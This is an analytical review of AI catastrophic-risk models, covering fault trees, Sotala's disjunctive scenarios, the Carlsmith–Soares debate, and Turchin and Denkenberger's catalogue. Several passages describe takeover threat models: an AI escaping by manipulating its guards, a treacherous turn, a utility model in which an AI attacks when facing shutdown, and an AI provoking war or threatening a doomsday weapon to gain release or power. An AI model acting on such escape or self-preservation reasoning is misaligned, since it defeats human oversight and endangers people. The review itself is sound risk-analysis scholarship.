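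The product would be correct if analysts asked for conditional probabilities, such as the chance that goal safety fails in a project where containment has already failed. But conditional probabilities are harder to estimate, and the number of possible correlations grows quickly with the number of inputs. Jackson and colleagues note that ten inputs have 45 pairs that might be correlated. The 30 basic events for goal safety have 435 such pairs.

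The experts' views may also be correlated. Baum and colleagues averaged the two positions separately for each condition, which treats the three disputes as unrelated. If one expert were right about everything, with each equally likely to be that expert, the combined estimate would be the average of 51% and 10%, or about 31%, instead of 26%.

Structural risk also makes failures in the tree more likely to occur together. Barrett and Baum mention that a race between projects might be a reason to launch a seed AI early, but the race isn't an event in the tree. A developer in a hurry might skip containment, safety research and outside review. An analyst who estimated each failure's probability separately could miss this common cause.

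The tree fits a single dangerous project best. Barrett and Baum allowed for a takeoff that produces several superintelligences, and for AIs that restrain one another. But the 2017 calculation gives the risk from one AI and leaves the effect of launching several to future research. If five projects each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would cause it is 41%. That figure excludes harm from conflict among the AIs, which has no gate of its own in the tree.

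Pathways that nobody thought of are harder to correct for. Many of the gates have an entry for "other" causes, like Bostrom's "Something unforeseen", but the top gate doesn't. Every route to the top event passes through recursive self-improvement and a decisive strategic advantage. Barrett and Baum chose this scenario deliberately and acknowledged that AI could do great harm in other ways. A calculation from their tree gives those other ways a probability of zero, and the result doesn't show that they were left out.

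*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) deals with this by splitting the total explicitly:

P(existential outcome) = P(outcome with a specified catastrophe) + P(outcome without it)

The second term covers possibilities such as people gradually and permanently losing power, and an analyst can leave it out only by openly assuming it is zero. Jackson and colleagues organised a workshop of 22 experts, where participants suggested that many current methods give only a lower bound on risk because they cover so few scenarios. The 25% estimate could therefore be too high for the one route it covers and still too low for the total risk from AI.

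### Pathway models in 2025

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, covered more routes, with flowcharts for six: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Barrett and Baum's entire tree would fit under sudden loss of control. In the flowchart for gradual loss of control, companies adopt capable AI widely, it displaces human workers, and people who can no longer afford basic necessities lose their autonomy. Unemployment, which had no cell in Yampolskiy's table, is a step toward catastrophe in this flowchart.

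Chin also described each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether one AI or several cause it, and whether the causes are linear or involve feedback loops. A fault tree is better suited to linear causes because its causes lead only upwards. The flowcharts have no probabilities, and each shows a single scenario, so they can't rank the six risks or show how much an intervention would help.

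Other researchers returned to quantitative estimates in 2025. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Murray and colleagues that estimates how often people attempt an attack, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage would follow, first without AI and then with it. Experts give ranges instead of single values, and a computer simulation carries the uncertainty through to the result. An accompanying study applied the method to cyberattacks, where researchers can start from past incidents and tests of AI systems. They have no comparable history for loss of control, the subject of Barrett and Baum's tree.

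## Sotala's map of separate routes to catastrophe (2016–2018)

Every route through Barrett and Baum's tree ends with a superintelligence that gains control of the world. Kaj Sotala, who with Yampolskiy had surveyed responses to AGI risk, thought most discussion was just as narrow. In the usual story, a research group builds an AGI, which becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators and takes over. Sotala agreed that this could happen but argued that it was one of many routes to catastrophe.

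Sotala first made the case in a series of blog posts, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016). "Disjunctive" means that any one of several routes would be enough to cause a catastrophe. He developed the argument in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, a chapter in a book that Yampolskiy edited, published in 2018 but dated 2019. A Polish translation, *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, followed in 2024.

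### Why refuting one story isn't enough

Critics had objected that the usual story requires every one of its steps to happen. The AI has to escape, become powerful enough to take over, and do so before anyone notices. According to Sotala, people who rejected one step often concluded that they could safely ignore the whole analysis.

Sotala accepted that a story with many specific details is easy to doubt, so he looked for other ways to reach the same outcome, as a computer security specialist looks for every way into a system. If four independent routes each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 19%. Proving one route impossible would eliminate the risk if it were the only route, but with four routes it lowers the total only to about 14%.

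This reply works only if the other routes are credible, and Sotala didn't estimate their probabilities. It also doesn't answer an objection to an assumption that all the routes share. Sotala divided the argument for AI risk into a claim about capability and a claim about values, both of which have to hold. They match the two main branches of Barrett and Baum's tree. His chapter maps the ways an AI could become capable enough to do serious harm and mostly leaves values aside. If Loosemore were right that an intelligent AI would correct its own bad goals, most of the routes would fail together.

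### The dimensions of the map

*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala's summary of the chapter, has a table of five dimensions, and a scenario combines options from each.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Strategic advantage | Decisive, or major |
| Capability at which the AI turns against people | Anywhere from very low to very high |
| Source of capability | Individual takeoff (hardware overhang, speed explosion or intelligence explosion); collective takeoff; crucial capabilities (biological warfare, cyberwarfare, social manipulation or something else); gradual shift in power |
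| Way of gaining autonomy | Escape (by manipulating people or exploiting a technical weakness); voluntary release (for profit, crime, ethics or desperation, or from confidence that the AI is weak or has good values); confined but effectively in control |
| Number of AIs | One, or several |

The table allows 648 combinations if the capability threshold is counted as either high or low. Many of them make little sense, and the number does not measure how likely a catastrophe is.

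Sotala thought the argument for catastrophic risk didn't need an assumption as strong as a decisive strategic advantage. An AI might destroy most of humanity and itself in the same attack, which would be a catastrophe even though the AI never dominated the world. He therefore defined a major strategic advantage as enough capability to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning a risk of serious harm worldwide and at least 10 million deaths.

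Sotala thought it was reasonable in many ways to prepare for the strongest possible AI, as Yudkowsky had. But if a decisive advantage turned out to be extremely unlikely, much of that safety work would look irrelevant. Some defences might also stop an AI from dominating the world but not from killing millions. Such a disaster could weaken institutions and make it harder to stop the next out-of-control AI, which might do even more damage.

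When would an AI turn against people? Sotala used a simplified model from the researcher Carl Shulman, in which a rational AI attacks if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation).

P is the AI's estimate of its chance of success, and U is how good it expects each outcome to be for its own goals. Suppose success is worth 100, failure 0 and continued cooperation 60. The AI attacks only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. If people are about to shut it down, cooperation might be worth only 5, and the AI would then attack at any chance above 5%.

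A weak AI can therefore have a reason to attack early. In a scenario Sotala called "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build prototypes that are not yet very capable. Each AI attacks despite poor odds because a stronger one might act first. Some do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

Other circumstances also change the threshold. An AI has more reason to attack if it can hide afterwards, if allies would protect it, or if it can hurt its opponents without destroying the power supply it needs. It has less reason if its goals give weight to people alive now. Sotala listed irrationality as a factor that could make an attack either more or less likely. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why a turn might come early than for predicting when it will, especially since developers may not know what the AI wants.

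The individual takeoff routes involve more, faster or smarter AI. In a hardware overhang, powerful computers exist before anyone knows how to program general intelligence. Once someone finds a suitable algorithm, it can run on thousands or millions of machines. In a speed explosion, an AI designs faster hardware, runs on it and designs the next generation sooner. Either process could help set off an intelligence explosion, which could lead to still faster hardware.

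Any work that people still have to do slows a speed explosion, as it does other takeoffs. Suppose the first generation of hardware takes two years to design and each later one takes half as long as the one before. All the design work would take less than four years. But if people also need six months to build each generation, ten generations would take five years to build. Sotala therefore thought a rapid speed explosion would require automating much of hardware manufacturing.

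In a collective takeoff, AIs trade and share ideas with one another much faster than they can with people, until together they can do everything humanity can. No single AI gets far ahead of the others. Sotala cited a scenario by the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall in which a community of AIs grows from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling roughly every seven months.

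A crucial capability could make an AI dangerous without making it superintelligent. An AI that was exceptionally good at cyberwarfare might do enormous damage while being mediocre at everything else. How capable it would need to be depends on the world's defences. Sotala pointed out that a person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. To critics who call superintelligence a confused idea because intelligence has many dimensions, he replied that an AI needs to excel only in the dimensions that would let it do harm.

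### Letting the AI out

Much earlier discussion of autonomy concerned escape, in which an AI tricks its guards or finds a technical flaw. Sotala gave more attention to people who would let it out. In the second post of his 2016 series, he argued that a cautious team may achieve little by confining its AI if another team later releases one on purpose.

Companies might release an AI because it would run a business better than people do, and competitors would feel pressure to follow. The risk of a malfunction might hold back large, established firms, but start-ups have less to lose. Sotala mentioned the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software glitch, but financial companies continued to trust algorithms with large sums.

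Others might release an AI because they thought it was wrong to confine it, or because they believed, correctly or not, that it was harmless. Someone who was dying or losing a war might accept even a small chance that the AI would save them. The chapter also lists criminals and terrorists. Under the 2019 split, these reasons are spread across all three perspectives. A terrorist's release is misuse, a researcher's mistaken confidence leads to an accident, and pressure from competitors is structural.

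An AI could also take control without being released. Officially it would only give advice, but after years of good advice nobody would want to risk their job by ignoring it. Sotala compared this to bureaucrats who follow procedures to the letter to avoid blame. Similarly, soldiers who trust a robot to locate snipers may in practice be following its orders, in which case giving the robot its own gun would only remove the formality of a human deciding to fire.

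### A fast route and a gradual one

Sotala combined the options into four example scenarios. In the "classic takeover", an AI becomes better than its programmers at designing AI and goes through an intelligence explosion. It escapes to the internet, secretly gathers resources and influence, and attacks only when it is strong enough to end humanity's dominance. This scenario combines a decisive advantage, a high threshold for turning against people, an intelligence explosion, escape and a single AI.

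The "gradual takeover" scenario follows Sotala and Yampolskiy's earlier account of firms replacing workers with machines until AIs make the decisions. Governments and individuals also hand over tasks, and upgrades turn some narrow AI systems into general ones. People know this is risky, but by then they depend on the systems, which are profitable and provide much that they like. The scenario's settings are a major advantage, a high threshold, a gradual shift in power, release for economic reasons and several AIs.

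The label "major" seems too weak for this scenario. AIs that make all the decisions would together be close to dominating the world, even if none could do so alone. Sotala's definitions fit a single AI with its own plan better than many systems that gain power together.

The two scenarios need different remedies. Better confinement might stop the classic takeover but would not help in the gradual one, where people deploy the systems willingly. Limits on how much authority companies may give AI could slow the gradual takeover but would not affect a secret project that leads to an intelligence explosion.

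### Carlsmith, Soares and the default outcome

Sotala's approach raises the question of whether an AI catastrophe requires many failures or could result from any one of them. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on this question.

In 2021, Carlsmith broke down the risk from power-seeking AI into six conditions, all of which must hold by 2070:

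1. People can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. Building ones that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the deployed systems seek power and do great damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
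6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

He estimated the probability of each condition, assuming the earlier ones held, then multiplied the estimates. The result was about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%.

Soares commented on Carlsmith's report in November 2021 and set out his own model the following July. He thought many things would have to go right for people to survive. Researchers would have to solve the technical problem of making AI safe in time, a leading organisation would have to recognise and use the solution, and governments would have to avoid getting in the way. He thought ruin was likely if any of these failed, and he put its probability in our lifetimes above 90%.

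The two models are connected by a rule of logic:

not (A and B and C) = (not A) or (not B) or (not C)

Anyone can describe the same situation by what survival requires or by what disaster requires. For example, if survival requires several successes, any single failure is enough for disaster. A person whose probabilities were consistent would get the same answer from either description.

In practice the form can influence the answer. If someone lists six conditions for catastrophe and gives each an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, the risk is about 26%. If the same person lists six requirements for survival and assigns 80% to each in the same way, the chance of survival is about 26% and the risk is about 74%. People tend to choose moderate probabilities for individual steps, so a long list makes the outcome it leads to look unlikely.

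Carlsmith and Soares disagree about what happens if nobody manages to change the course of events. Carlsmith starts from a world in which people keep control and lists what would have to happen for them to lose it, while Soares starts from one in which they lose it and lists what could prevent that. Neither list can show which starting point is right. That depends on matters such as whether a capable AI will seek power unless its designers find a way to prevent it, and whether it would succeed if it tried.

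One reader objected that Soares had assumed the AI would succeed without stating this as a premise. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues for that premise. An AI that could do science and engineering might quickly outperform people through any one of several advantages, such as faster thinking or greater skill at mathematics. This part of the argument is disjunctive, but it doesn't show that outperforming scientists would be enough to defeat humanity.

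Soares also accepted that his requirements were correlated, since a world competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the others, but he didn't expect humanity to become that competent.

Sotala's routes may be correlated. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 65%. Now suppose all ten depend on companies deploying AI with dangerous goals, which has a 12.5% chance of happening, and each route then has an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the total risk can't exceed 12.5%, however many routes depend on that same condition.

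If the routes depend mainly on AIs having dangerous goals, solving that problem would close most of them at once. The gradual takeover might remain, because people could lose control to AIs that faithfully serve competing companies. Sotala wrote that people need to deal with all the pathways, which is true if they have to block each one separately.

The forum entry describes both pure forms as simplifications. Sotala's map, like Barrett and Baum's tree, combines them, because an AI can gain power by several routes but must also have a reason to use it against people.

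### Catastrophe without a takeover

Later writers also considered catastrophes in which no AI has to seize power. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguished decisive from accumulative risk. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or permanent decline. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually make society less resilient, until some further event causes an irreversible collapse.

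Sotala's gradual takeover still ends with AIs holding power, whereas in accumulative risk the AIs may never gain a strategic advantage of any kind. Kasirzadeh compared the process to greenhouse gas emissions, where each addition seems minor but the total can cause irreversible change. She traced how a small fault might spread through connected systems and grow through feedback until it crossed a critical threshold.

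Kasirzadeh's main example is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Kasirzadeh argued that enough damage of this kind could lead to an existential catastrophe, although researchers usually treat such problems as social or ethical risks, separate from existential ones. The example is a thought experiment, though, and she didn't try to determine how much damage that would take.

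The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales developed a similar idea in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). The model consists of three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will interact in ways that make them much worse than they would be separately, and the combined harm will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales set out to show only that each claim is plausible enough to deserve investigation.

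His starting assumptions are nearly the opposite of those in the old story. No single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI pursues one goal without limit. He used the 2019 split to organise the harms. He classed cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons as misuse, and failures of AI in hospitals or power grids as accidents. He classed unemployment and the concentration of wealth as systemic harms, his term for the structural category.

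The most important part of the model is Bales's argument that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies can use up institutions' capacity, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people may be too well protected to notice the problems, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what to do.

A list of routes that would each suffice for disaster could miss one caused by several harms together, none of which would be enough alone. Suppose a society can cope with 100 units of damage a year, and five harms each cause 15. The total of 75 is manageable. But if each harm also reduces the society's capacity by 10 units, it can cope with only 50, and the same damage overwhelms it.

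Bales described three ways a polycrisis could become an existential catastrophe. A few people or countries might gain extreme and lasting power, institutions might hand over so many decisions to competing AIs that nobody could direct the result, or an AI might take over. In a society already in crisis, an AI would need less capability to succeed and might consider the attempt less risky. The older takeover scenario is therefore more plausible as the last stage of a polycrisis than as an attack on a society that is working well.

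The case depends on harmful interactions outweighing helpful ones. Bales acknowledged that a dramatic accident could lead to better regulation and that AI could strengthen cyber defences, but he left such benefits aside to examine how things might go badly wrong. Because his model omits them, it can't be used to judge whether a polycrisis is likely.

Remedies for different routes can also conflict. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting the most advanced models to governments and trusted organisations, which would reduce some risks but could concentrate power. Distributing AI widely and making its use more transparent would have the opposite effect. Bales tentatively suggested prioritising the prevention of concentrated power, because it is central to his routes to catastrophe. Someone mainly worried about bioterrorism might prefer the restrictions.

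## Turchin and Denkenberger's catalogue by AI power and agency (2018)

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018) classifies risks in a table by the AI's power and by the location of agency, meaning who or what makes the choices that lead to disaster. They built the catalogue around two questions that partly determine the right remedy for each risk, namely how long people have to prepare and whose behaviour has to change. They described Yampolskiy's table of causes and timing as a similar matrix with lower resolution.

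The catalogue grew out of a chart that Alexey Turchin showed to a LessWrong meetup in Moscow in June 2015 and then posted online as *A Map*. The chart arranged failures by the AI's level of development. At that time, Turchin thought an AI was unlikely to cause human extinction before it began to improve itself. He and David Denkenberger of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published the catalogue in 2018, and nearly half of the examples in its table came from the stage before self-improvement.

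### The two axes

The catalogue divides AI power into three ages. Narrow AI covers the systems of 2018 and the "robotic brains" that might soon follow, such as military drones that understand some language. Young AI is somewhat more capable than people but not yet superintelligent. It is improving itself and has to fight for its survival. Mature AI begins with a singleton that controls the Earth and may later spread through the galaxy.

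The table divides these ages into eight rows. Four of them cover young AI: human-level AI, the treacherous turn, "jailed" AI that has turned against its makers but is still confined, and "hidden" AI that has escaped but can't yet take over. The last three describe an AI's situation more than its power, since escaping doesn't in itself make an AI more capable.

Turchin and Denkenberger used power as a rough substitute for time, to show how long people have to prepare. They took their dates from a 2017 survey of AI researchers, which estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. Their table puts the singleton at about 2100.

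Turchin and Denkenberger based the agency axis on Torres's distinction between error and terror and added two possibilities. One is a person who takes a "rational" risk, such as a scientist whose dangerous experiment will bring fame if it succeeds. They put "rational" in quotation marks because such people ignore how many others are taking the same risk. The other is interaction, where the danger comes from what several agents do together.

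An AI can also become an agent itself, so the full table has ten columns. Here is one example from each.

| Where agency lies | Example | Age of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | A robot army receives the wrong command | Narrow |
| Human terror | Someone releases swarms of killer drones | Narrow |
| Humans taking "rational" risks | People adopt untested AI too early | Narrow |
| The AI's own errors and bugs | A singleton halts | Mature |
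| An AI that doesn't share human values | An AI stages a catastrophe in order to escape | Young |
| An AI that misunderstands human values | An AI told to make people happy produces smiling faces | Mature |
| An AI aligned with malevolent people | Someone programs an AI to be evil | Mature |
| Many interacting agents | An automated economy grows without needing people | Narrow |
| An AI without agency | AI helps to create a super-addictive drug | Narrow |
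| No AI, or an AI that doesn't act | Nobody controls other catastrophic risks | Narrow |

The columns are supposed to show whether to aim prevention at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI, but they don't always identify one target. Turchin and Denkenberger accepted that flaws in an AI's programming may count as human error until the AI has a model of itself and final goals of its own, after which they treated it as an agent. Their standard example of an unaligned AI is the "paperclip maximizer", a superintelligence fixated on making paperclips. This kind of AI has its own column, yet they wrote that the blame for it would lie with safety researchers or with an organisation that did too little safety research.

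*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also sorts catastrophes by agent, grouping extinction scenarios by who, if anyone, intends them.

### From computer viruses to a halted singleton

A virus with narrow AI would lack general intelligence but might write convincing messages and adapt itself to many kinds of hardware. It could read someone's email and then send a colleague what looks like the new version of an article. Turchin and Denkenberger imagined hacked autopilots crashing planes into nuclear power stations and infected factories producing toxic chemicals. They didn't expect a virus that affected only one such domain to cause extinction, which would take many viruses at once, or one designed for maximum damage that could infect almost every computer. If the viruses appeared gradually, antivirus companies could prepare for them.

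AI has since become much better at finding software vulnerabilities, a skill that such a virus would need. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview. The increase is mixed evidence for the scenario, because Anthropic's partners were using the model to find and fix bugs.

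A person could also use narrow AI to identify dangerous genomes and start several pandemics at once. In this scenario, as in the virus one, the AI does what its user wants, so research on giving AI good values would not prevent either.

A young AI is dangerous for a different reason. Its owners may switch it off and rival AIs may appear, so it has little time to secure its survival and gather resources, which it must do before it can pursue any final goal. Turchin and Denkenberger concluded that a paperclip maximizer and a truly benevolent AI would behave almost the same way at this stage, although the benevolent one might choose a less harmful method if that didn't endanger its success.

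While jailed, such an AI might provoke a nuclear war so that its operators release it to help them win. Even an AI that only gives advice could do harm. Turchin and Denkenberger retold a story by the science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem in which people ask an AI to stop population growth. It recommends a particular toothpaste and, separately, a treatment for baldness. Each activates a gene, and the two genes are dangerous only together. The AI is looking for the best solution to the problem it was given and is not trying to exterminate anyone.

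A young AI in hiding could use only fairly simple means, such as a crude biological weapon or a war between nuclear powers. A more advanced AI could build its own nanomachines and would probably be able to take over without killing anyone, so the weaker AI is more dangerous in this respect. The weaker AI might also build a doomsday weapon and threaten to use it unless it was given power over the world. Turchin and Denkenberger thought that even a benevolent AI might do this if it expected to do enough good after winning. If it had to carry out the threat 99% of the time, the gamble would still have positive expected value, provided it valued victory at more than 99 times the loss from human extinction.

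If several AIs become powerful at about the same time, they may go to war. People could die as bystanders, just as a nuclear winter could kill people in countries that took no part in the nuclear war. An AI that cares about people might even endanger them, because an indifferent rival could blackmail it by threatening to kill them. Two benevolent AIs might also fight over what is good, which Turchin and Denkenberger compared to the wars between Christian countries during the Reformation.

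A singleton could also go wrong by itself while keeping the benevolent goals its makers gave it, if its beliefs or definitions changed what those goals required. If it came to believe in an afterlife, it might kill people to send them to paradise. If it counted unborn people or extraterrestrials as "humans", it might decide that living people threatened a larger future civilisation.

The last danger is that a singleton stops working. By then it might control critical infrastructure, brain implants and the defences against other AIs, and all of these would fail with it. Its robots might keep running without supervision and start wars. The halt could result from a hardware fault, a bug introduced while the AI was rewriting its own code, or what Turchin and Denkenberger called a "philosophical landmine". For example, the AI might notice that no observation can prove what anyone ought to do,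 conclude that its goals are arbitrary and stop pursuing them.

Turchin took part of this idea from the Russian-language blog hitthelimit, whose author suggested that every sufficiently complex AI halts. In the 2015 post accompanying his map, Turchin also mentioned a Vernor Vinge novel in which hostile AIs stop all visible activity after about ten years. He defended using fiction to explain an idea, but a novel isn't evidence of how likely a halt is.

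The mathematical support is also weaker than Turchin and Denkenberger suggested. They cited Alan Turing's halting problem and concluded that nobody can predict whether or when an AI will halt. Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will halt. Programmers can still prove that many particular programs will or won't halt.

### Orphaned risks

Turchin and Denkenberger called risks "orphaned" if someone had mentioned them in the literature but researchers no longer discussed them. They attributed this to some risks being less fashionable and others getting lost in conflicts between groups of researchers. In their account, public debate had gathered around two extremes, unemployment and the paperclip maximizer.

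Most of the neglected risks lay between these poles or beyond them. Turchin and Denkenberger named several as new or underexplored: viruses equipped with narrow AI, bioterrorists using narrow AI, threats from young AI, wars between AIs and the halting of a mature AI. They were most worried about the viruses and young AI, because these would come sooner and the methods proposed for controlling more advanced AI wouldn't stop them.

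Turchin and Denkenberger said the classification helped them identify several new risks. It probably helped less with halting, which was already on Turchin's map three years earlier. Many of the other scenarios came from papers, blogs and novels. The table's main contribution was to put them beside better-known risks, so readers could see that they belonged to the same subject.

Some neglected risks may not deserve more attention. The article includes an attack by an alien AI and the possibility that an AI comes to doubt its own existence. Researchers might ignore these because they are unfashionable topics or because researchers have considered them and found them improbable, and the catalogue doesn't distinguish between the two reasons.

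### A seven-day lead

To test the conventional view that one AI will rise far ahead of the rest, Turchin and Denkenberger estimated how soon a second team would succeed after the first. They put the number of teams working on AGI at about 100 and assumed that all of them were within two years of each other, with their successes spread evenly over that period.

average gap = length of the period ÷ number of teams = 730 days ÷ 100 ≈ 7 days

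Turchin and Denkenberger argued that self-improvement takes time because an AI has to test each new version of itself, so a week might not be enough to gain a decisive advantage. In that case, several AIs would be taking off at once, with chaotic results. The first AI would have little time to hide and a strong reason to stop the others, possibly by causing a global catastrophe.

The result depends entirely on two uncertain inputs. Turchin and Denkenberger counted about ten main players, such as Google, among the much larger number of groups. If only those ten could succeed, the average gap would be 73 days. In a companion chapter, *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, they considered 1,000 teams spread randomly over one year and got a gap of about eight hours, though they acknowledged that most of these teams were working on narrow AI.

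The table below shows how the gap changes. The last column gives the number of other teams that would succeed within 30 days of the first, if the successes were evenly spaced.

| Teams | Period | Average gap | Others within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | about 9 hours | 82 |
| 100 | 2 years | 7 days | 4 |
| 10 | 2 years | 73 days | 0 |
| 100 | 10 years | 37 days | 0 |

If a takeoff lasted 30 days, five AIs would take off together in the second row but only one in the third. A change in the number of teams well within Turchin and Denkenberger's own uncertainty therefore reverses their conclusion.

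*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) relied on openly published information, so it could have missed secret projects. EPFL's encyclopedia-style page *Artificial general intelligence* gives the 2020 count as 72 active projects in 37 countries. With 72 teams, the average gap would be about ten days. But a count of projects gives a few hobbyists the same weight as a large company, and most of the projects may have had no realistic chance of finishing first.

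The two-year period has even less support, because Turchin and Denkenberger stated it as an estimate and gave no data for it. The even spacing also matters, because they needed the gap between the first two teams, not the average gap. If the dates instead followed a bell curve, with 95% of the 100 teams succeeding within the same two years, most teams would finish near the middle and the few early ones would be further apart. The expected gap between the first and second would be about two months.

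Turchin and Denkenberger supported the idea of a close finish with historical examples. Two inventors filed patents for the telephone within hours of each other, and a Soviet sample-return probe crashed on the Moon in 1969 while Apollo 11 was there. These examples show that close finishes happen, but not how common they are, because they were chosen for being close.

Measurements of recent models suggest longer leads. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into an index of AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year. After another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

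Seven weeks is about seven times the paper's estimate, but it isn't a direct test of that estimate, because companies choose when to release their models and sometimes overtake their own. A lead on ordinary tests may also be a poor guide to who will first build an AI that can improve itself.

A short lead at the start could also grow or shrink. Bostrom expected it to grow, because each improvement would make the next one easier. Yampolskiy argued that progress in intelligence might slow as it advances, in which case the second AI would catch up. Turchin and Denkenberger added that a team that learned of a rival's launch might start its own AI before it was ready. The gap would then depend partly on what the teams know about each other. The division of 730 by 100 leaves this out, but formal models of AI races deal with it directly.

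### Interacting agents

The column for interacting agents comes closer to structural risk than anything else in the older tables. Turchin and Denkenberger explained it with a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no one can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Perfectly rational agents can get stuck in one that is bad for all of them. They gave arms races and the tragedy of the commons as examples, and wrote that society-wide measures may prevent such processes but regulating any one agent will not.

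A small version of the tragedy of the commons shows why. Ten herders share a pasture. An extra cow earns its owner 10 but does 20 worth of damage to the grass, and that loss is split equally among all ten. The owner bears only 2 of it, so adding a cow gains them 8. But if all ten add one, each earns 10, loses 20 and ends up 10 worse off.

If the government forbids only one herder from adding a cow, the other nine still add one, because each still gains by it. Each of the nine ends up 8 worse off instead of 10, and the herder who can't add a cow ends up 18 worse off. A rule for all ten would leave everyone with the original pasture.

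This is very close to the test that Zwetsloot and Dafoe used nine months later to separate structural risk from accidents and misuse. In both tests, changing one agent leaves the danger about the same. Yampolskiy had hinted at this idea in his sentence about groups of safe AIs, but the 2018 article gave the idea its own column, an explanation and a remedy.

The column's five examples don't fully match the explanation. They are unemployment caused by AI, an automated economy that no longer needs people, robots replacing humans, a cold war between two AIs, and an attack by an alien AI. None is a race between developers, although the text mentions arms races. The alien attack doesn't require a trap, since one aggressor is enough. The three economic examples fit better, because a company that refused to automate might lose its customers to one that did.

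Early in the article, Turchin and Denkenberger said they would not discuss technological unemployment, because they were interested only in extinction or the end of civilisation. They still included it in the catalogue as the first step in a longer process. If human labour lost its value, people might decline like a species that loses its habitat, without anyone hunting them. They thought this could make humanity an endangered species in about 100 years.

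Making interaction a separate column also means that a case can fit in more than one place. A company that releases an unsafe AI because its competitors are about to release theirs could go under "rational" risk or under interaction. If the release failed because of a programmer's slip, it could go under human error too. Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledged that accidents usually combine errors at several levels, but they held that most have one main contributor and that most prevention should focus there. They applied this to the fatal Uber crash. That advice suits a table with one entry per case, but it also encourages the habit that Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised, of looking for the one agent closest to the harm.

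Chin, who described the catalogue's two axes alongside Yampolskiy's, avoided this problem by making the number of agents a separate dimension. A risk can then be classified as both unintentional and the result of several agents interacting.

### Empty cells and missing probabilities

The table has 80 cells, and 26 contain an example. Some of the others are empty for good reason, since a human programmer is unlikely to make a simple coding error in an AI that already controls the galaxy. Other gaps are harder to justify. All three columns for purely human agency are empty from human-level AI onwards, although people could still make mistakes or take risks once AI is powerful.

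Sotala's map includes some of the combinations missing from the catalogue. A company that releases a confined AI for profit would be taking a "rational" risk with a jailed AI, and a researcher who wrongly believed it harmless would be committing a human error. Turchin and Denkenberger left both cells blank and didn't explain whether a blank cell means that a combination is impossible, improbable or one they hadn't thought of.

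Another problem is that the rows follow a single AI, from its first self-improvement through rebellion and escape to control of the world. Turchin and Denkenberger took this baseline from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but their seven-day estimate suggests that several AIs would rise together, and the table has no row for that. It puts the cold war between two AIs in the row for a singleton, even though a singleton is by definition the only power at the top.

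The number of entries also doesn't measure the size of a risk. Narrow AI has 12 of the 26 examples, young AI has 6 and mature AI has 8. Yet Turchin and Denkenberger expected AI failures to be most probable and most serious between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AIs gain global power, a period that largely matches young AI, which has the fewest entries. Their inference that many known ways of failing suggest there are more to come is also weak, because anyone can lengthen a list by dividing one scenario into several.

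The examples also differ greatly in severity. Turchin and Denkenberger defined a catastrophe as human extinction or the end of civilisation, but an addictive drug or mass unemployment would have to set off a long series of further events to cause either. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, it is harder to show that AI could wipe out humanity than that it could badly disrupt society.

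Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that no single solution covers every risk. Their stronger arguments for this depend on what particular remedies can do, so the arguments would hold even if the list were much shorter. Good values in a superintelligence wouldn't stop a criminal with a narrow-AI virus. A permanent ban on advanced AI would close many of the routes in the table, but it would leave people without an AI that could protect them from engineered pandemics. The catalogue has a column for AI that doesn't exist for this reason.

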